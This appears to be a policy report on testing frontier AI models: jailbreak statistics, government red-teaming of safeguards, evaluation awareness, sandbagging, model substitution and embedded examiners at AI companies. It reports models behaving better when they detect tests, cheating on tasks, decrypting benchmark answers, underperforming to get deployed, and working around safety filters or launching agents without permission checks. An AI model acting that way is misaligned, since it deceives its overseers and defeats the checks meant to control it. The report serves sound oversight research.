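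Grading errors make this worse. Timm and colleagues used AI graders to decide which attacks had worked, and checked them against human reviewers on a sample of 600. The AI graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. If they missed the same share for every technique, one that worked every time would score about 76%, barely enough to qualify. In biology they missed 33%, so a technique that always worked would score 67% and not qualify. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because ten biology techniques qualified on an earlier version of Grok. Still, finding no qualifying techniques in biology is weaker evidence than it looks.

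### What 3,000 clean tests can rule out

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^3,000. That chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower for any higher failure rate, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The same shortcut as before, 3 divided by the number of tests, gives this figure.

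If users send the model 10 million similar requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 daily failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 tests are too few to rule out 10,000 failures. To rule out more than ten failures a day with the same confidence, an examiner would need about 3 million clean tests.

Graders that miss 23.6% of failures raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.13%, or about 13,000 failures a day. Repetitive tests can raise it much more. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 requests, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, and the bound could be close to 10%. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may not be true if it can tell them apart.

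### Why an attacker breaks the calculation

The bound applies to requests drawn at random from the same pool as the tests. Ordinary customers' requests may fit that description, but an attacker learns from each refusal, changes approach, and reuses whatever works.

If one request in 100 million got past a model's safeguards, 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss it. At 10 million ordinary requests a day, the model would fail about once every ten days, but it would fail every time for an attacker who had found such a request. A clean run of random tests is therefore informative only about the failure rate in ordinary use.

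FAR.AI's library allows more than 100 million combinations. Its software tried 1,000 of them on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. If that sample was roughly representative, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or 300,000, could still work. FAR.AI also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Dziemian and colleagues point out that such attacks have easily beaten defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

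Running more random tests wouldn't establish how well a model resists a determined attacker. It is more useful to know how many hours skilled testers spent adapting their attacks, what access they had, and the worst failure they found. This information doesn't provide a confidence level, and its value depends on the testers' skill.

### Government testers at OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed accounts of governments repeating the cycle date from September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute tested again. The teams met about once a week.

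The testers had much more access than a real attacker would. They could use models without some of the guardrails and read the monitoring system's written reasoning, and OpenAI turned off the mechanism that bans suspicious accounts. They produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described how the way OpenAI had built the product let harmful material in or out without triggering the filters, which someone testing the model alone would probably have missed.

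OpenAI reports that UK AISI judged the safeguards to have become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so a real attacker would probably have lost their account first. The likelihood of detection is a useful measure to add to expert hours, because a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find is less worrying if the attacker is likely to be caught in the second hour.

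The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After further work, they combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. If the exercise had been shorter, the testers might well have reported both flaws as harmless. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

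Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI successive versions of its classifiers, the filters that spot and block jailbreaks, and both institutes kept testing after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), one universal jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking the technique. Anthropic also found that bug bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws that require deep technical knowledge.

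NIST and UK AISI both directed readers to the companies' posts, so the posts are unlikely to seriously misdescribe the work. But neither post compares success rates or expert hours before and after the fixes. The posts are good evidence that repeated testing finds serious flaws and gets them fixed, but much weaker evidence of how much safer the products became.

By 2026, pre-launch testing could be extensive. Anthropic reported that the US government, UK AISI, private groups and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested up to December 2025.

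### Certificate, display or measurement

Despite those thousands of hours of testing, the Commerce Department learned of Amazon's bypass within three days of the launch. The bypass, which Anthropic considers minor, wasn't universal, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. But it does show how little a clean result can guarantee. FAR.AI warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that surviving its attacks is "not a certificate of safety".

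Companies can also use red-teaming for show. A company can pick sympathetic testers, keep them away from its weakest product, and then announce how many hours they worked. The public cannot tell from the hours how many failures the testers found, how serious they were, or how many are still unfixed. A long search that finds nothing could mean strong safeguards or poor testers. The risk of a misleading test is greatest when the company controls both the scope of the test and what the public hears about it.

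Having outsiders control publication helps, but companies can still take part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped to design the 2026 contest, and some of their employees co-wrote the paper, even though it reported that every model failed, including their own companies' models.

The better reply to both criticisms is that repeated testing can measure whether defences are improving, even though it can't show that they are good enough. Timm and colleagues put Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 through the same attacks. In biology, the expert's universal jailbreaks fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model did about the same or worse. xAI could have truthfully advertised the improvement in biology, but anyone with the full comparison would have seen that the safeguards had not improved overall.

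The same comparison can't show whether the stronger models' safeguards got better or worse, because the testers found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or their successors. To track changes in a well-defended model's safeguards, a regulator needs attacks strong enough to succeed sometimes.

Continuous red-teaming has to allow for attackers getting better. Suppose testers needed two hours to break a model in April, and a different team needed nine hours in August. The safeguards may have improved, or the second team may be less skilled. Even if the first team came back and took two hours again, the safeguards might have improved, because the team would have had four months to learn.

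A regulator could deal with this by having several new testers attack both versions in August, half starting with each. If they typically break the April version in two hours and the August version in nine, the safeguards have probably improved, unless the newer version also refuses many more legitimate questions. If both versions take two hours but the saved attacks from April no longer work, the developer has probably blocked individual attacks without making the model much harder to break. The developer would have to keep the April model and its safeguards available for this comparison after customers had moved on.

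## When a model or a developer behaves differently under inspection

Comparing the April and August versions of a model is only informative if both behave in the test as they do for customers, and if the developer has supplied the versions its customers got. Either condition can fail, and the failures have different names:

- Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves.
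- Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, means scoring below real ability on purpose. A model may do it after recognising a test, or because its developer trained it to.
- Model substitution, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines it, means that a provider covertly uses a different model from the one it advertises. For an examiner, a covert change to the model's settings or safeguards matters just as much.

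Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 dangerous biology requests from an examiner, but only 430 when the same requests come from the public. The model could have recognized that it was being tested (evaluation awareness), or the developer could have given the examiner a different model from the one the public uses (substitution). Deliberate underperformance would more likely appear in a test of the model's biology knowledge, where a low score makes strong safeguards look unnecessary.

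### How often models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation served a practical need. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 at telling tests from real use. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

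A model that can recognise a test when asked may never consider, during a test, whether it is being tested, so Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound. That assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The models may also be partly recognising a writing style. Among the real conversations, differences in which AI model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like they seemed.

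Developers can look for signs that a model is aware of being tested even when it doesn't say so. For its Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic ran the model through simulated scenarios, removed those that mentioned testing, and used a tool that translates the model's activations into words. The tool found awareness of testing in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were unclear. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside the company, it flagged seven, or 0.3%. The coding work was also less dramatic than the scenarios, which may explain some of the difference.

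Later models seem to be more aware that they are being evaluated. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported that this awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, released in November, and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures count whole transcripts, so they are not comparable with the 7.6% figure.

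Training probably causes part of the rise in evaluation awareness. *Where We Are on Evaluation Awareness*, a 2026 survey, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of one set of artificial scenarios early in post-training and in 80% by the end. Anthropic had trained the model on very similar scenarios. Filtering out training examples that show awareness may not solve the problem. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed such examples from an early stage of training and awareness still rose.

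The survey reports that awareness of being tested was so common in early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, did not think its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo gave no formal verdict on the model.

### What changes when a model notices

Models often behave better when they recognise a test. In an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with being tested, and misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Most of the increase was in helping users with harmful requests, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Weakening unrelated patterns had smaller effects or no clear effect. Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, the model behaved better than an unaltered Opus 4.6. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports that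 covert harmful behaviour similarly increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it.

A much simpler experiment found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat, then added one line telling it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs with a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. But if the result holds up, an examiner whose test Fable 5.2 easily recognised would have seen about a fifth of the cheating.

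Other results suggest that models can behave worse when they suspect a test. In a 2025 experiment covered by the survey, Xiong and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look like ordinary requests, and deception fell by about 25% on average. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model complied even though its activations suggested it had taken the scenario for a fake test of whether it would refuse. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, a study of open models, found that awareness of being tested affected safety differently in different models. An examiner therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

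Tests of ability can also overstate or understate what a model can do. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some runs Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. This would have inflated its score. According to the survey, Meta's Muse Spark underperformed in Apollo's tests so that Meta would still deploy it.

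Anthropic checked 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The tests were run on Mythos 5.1 and a version without safeguards. An AI grader rated none of the transcripts above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. That is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic calls the check lightweight, and it relied on transcripts alone. In a study by Taylor, Black and colleagues, auditors could not reliably identify models trained to underperform from their outputs.

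### Volkswagen's laboratory results

Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is the best-known case of a company deceiving its examiners. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised the official test. The test was easy to tell from ordinary driving because it took place in a laboratory and followed a fixed, published driving pattern. The software ran the emissions controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

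Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving cars on public roads with measuring equipment on board, but they could not tell what caused it. When California's air regulator investigated, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. The regulator tested updated cars and found their emissions still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception only after officials threatened not to approve its 2016 models.

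The road measurements found the problem, but getting an explanation took a second round of tests and the power to block sales. This is a good argument for letting AI examiners return after a developer says it has fixed a problem.

The Volkswagen case is an imperfect match for model substitution, because an official who compared a test car with one from a showroom would have found the same software in both. The closest AI example is milder. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public leaderboard, that was tuned for conversation, and released a different version. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but LMArena complained that Meta hadn't done what it expected of developers.

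### Comparing the supplied model with the public one

An examiner can check for substitution by putting the same questions to the supplied model and the public product. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the examiner has to compare two large sets of answers.

Suppose the examiner collects answers to the same 300 questions from each. A program measures how much the two sets of answers differ, for example in length and word choice. For each question, it then randomly swaps the two answers or leaves them in place, and it measures the difference between the sets again. It repeats this 10,000 times. If only 20 of the shuffled versions differ at least as much as the originals, two sets from the same model would show a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. The examiner can then be fairly confident that something is different.

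An examiner's questions should look like normal traffic. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends this because a dishonest provider could otherwise spot the questions and treat them differently.

Differences in behavior under inspection can have causes other than deceit. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so their answers to biology questions would differ. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Fable 5's filters passed requests to Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding tool, evaluators had to search separate logs to see which model had replied.

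Some differences are deliberately hard for users to see. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its system card that for a narrow set of requests about building frontier models, it would alter the query or steer the model without telling the user. After strong criticism, it switched within 48 hours to a visible fallback, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. An examiner who had read the original system card would have known to look for the hidden changes. Developers should therefore have to list in advance every difference between the version they supply to the examiner and the public one, so that the examiner can concentrate on finding any they left out.

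*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a statistical method that tries to allow for honest differences. It uses the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising each public answer would be if that model had written it. Honest choices, such as a setting that makes answers more varied, tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the method adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

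The researchers tested it on 26 honest services offering two open models, and false alarms occurred in at most 6.9% of tests on any of them. They also simulated providers that secretly sent some requests to another model. These are the chances of catching such a provider with 200 ordinary-looking requests when the claimed model was Qwen3.8-27B:

| Secret substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
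| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek model | 94% | 100% | 100% |

The method works well for most substitutes, but it almost never detected the previous version of the model on the developer's own platform. This is worrying because a developer with something to hide might well use a model closely related to its public one.

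A regulator could apply the same method by obtaining the supplied model's weights and scoring the public product's answers against them. Without the weights, it could only compare the product's answers with the supplied model's. Two methods that compare answers failed to detect the substitution in *API-TAIL*'s main short-answer tests, in which 10% of requests went to the substitute and the researchers allowed for the same honest differences. Access also determined the result when Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that swaps individual responses.

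### Whether surprise visits help

Continuing access makes it harder for a developer to substitute a special model during inspections. A developer needs to prepare such a model only once for a single visit, but if examiners may return at any time, it would have to maintain the model for years, update it with every release, and keep a growing number of employees quiet. Unannounced tests through ordinary customer accounts are even harder to prepare for.

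Repeated testing also produces more false alarms. At the highest false-alarm rate in the *API-TAIL* study, an honest developer tested every month would have about a 58% chance of at least one alarm in a year. A regulator should therefore respond to an alarm by asking questions and running a larger test before accusing anyone.

Surprise inspections do much less to address evaluation awareness. Volkswagen's software would have recognised the laboratory test on any day, and an AI model can likewise recognise an artificial scenario from its content. Repeating the same scenarios may make the problem worse if developers train on them. METR found that Opus 4.6 behaved well on the original prompts from a published test of whether models fake good behaviour, but misbehaved on reworded versions. METR took this as a sign that the model had learned the particular prompts.

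More time still helps, because the examiner can write new scenarios, vary the wording, and test checkpoints from different stages of training to see when evaluation awareness rises. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously for awareness and sandbagging.

### Internals, realistic tests and records

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with evaluation awareness. Access to internals lets them find awareness the model doesn't mention and measure what happens when they suppress it. But the tools are unreliable. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview with a tool that translates activations into words, and the results agreed only weakly with those of a second detector. The translation tool is itself an AI model and can invent details. Suppression may also stop a model from mentioning a test without removing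 all of its awareness.

Realistic tests are harder for a model to recognise as tests. OpenAI has built tests from anonymised user conversations, and its models could barely tell them from real use, according to the survey. Such tests are least useful for rare, dangerous situations, because few real conversations contain them. The tests can also become easier to recognise if developers train on them. Anthropic seeds some of its simulated scenarios with real internal sessions, but does so sparingly, partly because a transcript written by one model can look out of place to another.

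Records of real use are the closest equivalent to road measurements of Volkswagen's cars, because the model has no test to recognise. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found it working around safety filters, or starting other agents with permission checks switched off, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. An examiner who read 1,000 responses at random would have at least a 90% chance of seeing none of this, so examiners need automated searches of much larger samples.

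The developer also keeps the records, and could leave some out. Examiners could compare the records with other evidence, such as billing data or users' own copies of conversations. Brundage and colleagues define several levels of assurance, and think auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest.

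## Examiners stationed inside the company

An examiner who relies on a developer's records can check them much better from inside the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work within the developer, usually in its offices, with access like an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for the idea so far. GovAI, an AI policy research group, published the paper on 21 September, soon after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host such examiners.

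Most outside testing has been remote. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4, and remote testers normally work through a query interface. They can learn how a checkpoint responds to their queries, but they can't see what tools the company's own agents have, which of those agents' actions the monitors cover, or who reads alerts overnight. The developer could build a copy of those systems for them, but they would struggle to confirm it was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

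A company's internal auditors can already see inside it, but they are employees and normally report to management and the board. An embedded examiner works for someone else and can usually publish at least some of the findings. The examiner also depends on the company more than a remote tester does, because its staff have to grant each log-in and explain how each system works.

### Seven things to agree on

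Charnock and colleagues list seven questions that a developer and its examiners have to settle. The strong answers below mostly follow their recommendations.

| Question | A weak answer | A strong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | One system, which the developer picks | Monitoring of internal agents, the controls that confine them, and model alignment, with room to go further |
| Information | Documents that the developer selects | Live systems, staff and records, on a par with employees who do similar work |
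| Duration | A few days | A continuous presence |
| Timing | Whenever the developer issues an invitation | Regular reviews, plus extra ones after incidents and major changes |
| Terms | Left vague until a dispute arises | Access, independence and legal protection agreed in advance |
| Disclosure | A statement that a review took place | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
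| Escalation | No agreed route | A senior safety officer, then the board, and eventually a government body |

The scope of examiners' access matters because the problem may be in an area they aren't allowed to look at. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic, yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the hacking tests behind the Hugging Face incident. An examiner allowed to check only the percentage might have confirmed it and missed this gap.

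To assess alignment, the examiner needs to see training as it happens. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. To catch changes like this, Apollo Research wants outsiders to conduct "training-run assessments", which would cover intermediate checkpoints, the tasks and rewards in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

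Examiners learn the most when they can use documents, staff and live systems together. Suppose a policy requires a person to review every serious alert. An engineer might admit that the queue is usually two days long, and a harmless test alert would show whether anyone responds at all. This is a realistic thing to check, since Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its own monitoring. However, employees may censor themselves around examiners or move awkward conversations to channels the examiners can't read.

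A short visit has a predictable cost, but the examiners may run out of time just as they find something. A developer that chooses when to invite them may pick a time when it expects favorable findings. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because internal systems change so often, and because examiners who stay can check whether a fix still works months later. Where that isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews without a fixed end date. Developers would also notify examiners of agreed triggers, such as a big jump in a model's abilities or a failed safety control, though this still relies on developers to notice and report them.

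The terms should include a way to ask for more access, since nobody can predict everything an investigation will need. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant such requests unless they can give a specific reason not to. They also suggest that developers offer a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue examiners for good-faith work within the agreed scope. Developers have legal worries too, because a court may demand an examiner's records. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

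A weak answer to one question can undo strong answers to the others. A permanent team with full access and no right to publish could help the developer a great deal, but the public would learn nothing from it. The public would learn little more from a team that can publish everything it finds but can examine only one unimportant system.

### A visit to Anthropic and an investigation at OpenAI

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic fixed at least one within a day. METR published a report, and Anthropic could have sensitive information removed from it. The visit was a one-off, with a follow-up only tentatively planned, and METR's public account describes no formal way to escalate a problem that Anthropic refused to fix.

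The second visit followed the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had seven questions to answer, mainly about what the agents did and why. The earlier incidents during training were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. The investigators could not query the main model and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' message board.

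OpenAI had planned for two days on site, but it invited the investigators back twice, first to clarify how it had put the data together and then to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits improved the report. For example, until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a term used throughout the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. It was an agent's name, and an agent with that name was directing much of the work.

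OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the visit. METR reported that, except in places METR marked, the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI limited quotations from the models' private reasoning to 30 in the public report, while the investigators' confidential report had more than 100.

These visits are good evidence that outsiders can learn useful things within days or weeks, but weaker evidence for a permanent presence, which neither involved. METR announced in October that in a later exercise, more like the March visit, one METR and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and again found new vulnerabilities.

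### METR's standing team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Сизов (2026) reports in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have company laptops, desks, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. He adds that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

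METR publishes its own assessments, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised examiners "ongoing access", so the arrangement has no planned end.

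On paper, this is the strongest of the arrangements so far, but it applies only to METR. Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI named four groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

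Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They will examine whether training rewards this behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice it. OpenAI is providing selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring records and access to researchers.

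Apollo treats what it calls "meta-transparency" as essential. This is the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and what it could not examine. That right stops a company from passing off a narrow review as a broad one, though it can't recover a missing finding.

METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to another METR test of its monitoring.

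Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the clearest account of the limits on its work. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, on OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each team member and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It expects a fuller assessment in early 2027.

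Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug and align models in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and a regulator shouldn't count this work as an independent examination, however useful it may be to OpenAI.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication and redaction |
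| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | METR's report, with sensitive information removed |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three people, six days | Transcripts and the message board, but no queries to the main model | METR's report; OpenAI could redact anything non-public beyond the scope and terms |
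| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | METR's reports; no veto, and redactions only in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
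| METR at OpenAI, from November | Two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR's findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | Transluce's report, without results on internal-only models; OpenAI may ask to redact non-public information |
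| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Interpretability researchers, working alongside OpenAI's | Models' internals during training | Mostly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons published |

Many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but also welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the assessors are credible. Both judgments seem fair, since Apollo and METR can study training records that almost no outsider had seen before, but OpenAI chose the records.

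### Who controls what the public learns

In early November METR published an unusually deep assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, although three weeks earlier it had announced much narrower categories for redaction.

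Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company automates its research would interest its competitors. Even so, readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument, because outside experts can't check the reasoning. That is better than taking Anthropic's word, since METR has no product to sell. METR also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

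METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a statement that a company with a veto might well have blocked.

Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer's offhand remark may be wrong. But conversations are often the only source for what nobody wrote down, such as an alert that the staff on duty decided to ignore. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, which makes the rule less harmful.

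Transluce's agreement has a larger gap, because it prevents the group from publishing any results on internal-only models. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar problem in December, its full report would go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public version would have to omit the results.

When to publish findings is also in dispute. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but a fixed deadline would keep the company from using the delay to withhold a finding indefinitely.

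Charnock and colleagues discuss a much bigger concession, an exit clause that lets a developer block publication as long as the public learns that a review took place. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also remove the worst findings from the record, and readers could mistake the bare announcement for a good result. They ultimately recommend that examiners keep editorial control and that developers have no power to block the findings.

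### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps examiners continuously on site at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Charnock and colleagues draw on both examples.

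The nuclear rules are very close to what AI examiners are asking for. Federal regulations require a nuclear plant to give a resident inspector immediate access equivalent to a regular employee's. Staff may not warn one another that the inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. In banking, an examiner can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

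METR has none of these powers at Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could do little besides complain publicly, and Anthropic could keep training models. At the other extreme, an American slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

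Publication also matters more when examiners lack public authority. Bank examination reports are confidential, but supervisors don't depend on publication because they can order a bank to change. Private examiners can only persuade the company or inform the public, so a redaction takes away much of their influence.

Some of the apparent differences from nuclear and bank supervision matter less. OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff, but countries must also consent to the individual inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear sites, partly to protect industrial secrets. Payment isn't always a problem either, since banks and nuclear plants pay for their own supervision through compulsory fees, which they can't withdraw when they dislike a finding. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of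 control*, but it accepts access and free use of models, both of which a company can withdraw. It used about $400,000 worth of model time at OpenAI.

Public inspectors can fail too. The OCC had examiners inside Wells Fargo for years, with the access and authority to act, while the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not authorised. The agency's own 2017 review found that it had missed chances to act earlier.

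### Hungary's proposal

Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier developers. These teams would have the access of an embedded examiner and could pass serious findings straight to the AI Office, which has the power to act on them.

The AI Act's evaluation rules do not mention entering offices or interviewing staff, so a permanent team of examiners would probably need either the developer's consent or a new law. Most of these offices are in the United States, where the government has made a point of resisting foreign regulation of its AI companies.

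Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but not sufficient, because developers would still define much of what counts as safe. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done what it declined to do. This was cautious, but it was a judgment about which mistake to risk, and OpenAI did not distinguish it from a technical decision in the system card. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to keep a public list of where developers make such judgments. An EU team inside OpenAI could then ask for the reasons behind each one, instead of only checking that the company had followed its own method.

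### When examiners grow close to their hosts

People who share an office for months tend to become friendly, and an examiner may start to see problems as the company does. Examiners may also have professional reasons to be lenient, since an evaluator that writes a harsh report may not be invited back, and a researcher may hope to work for the developer one day.

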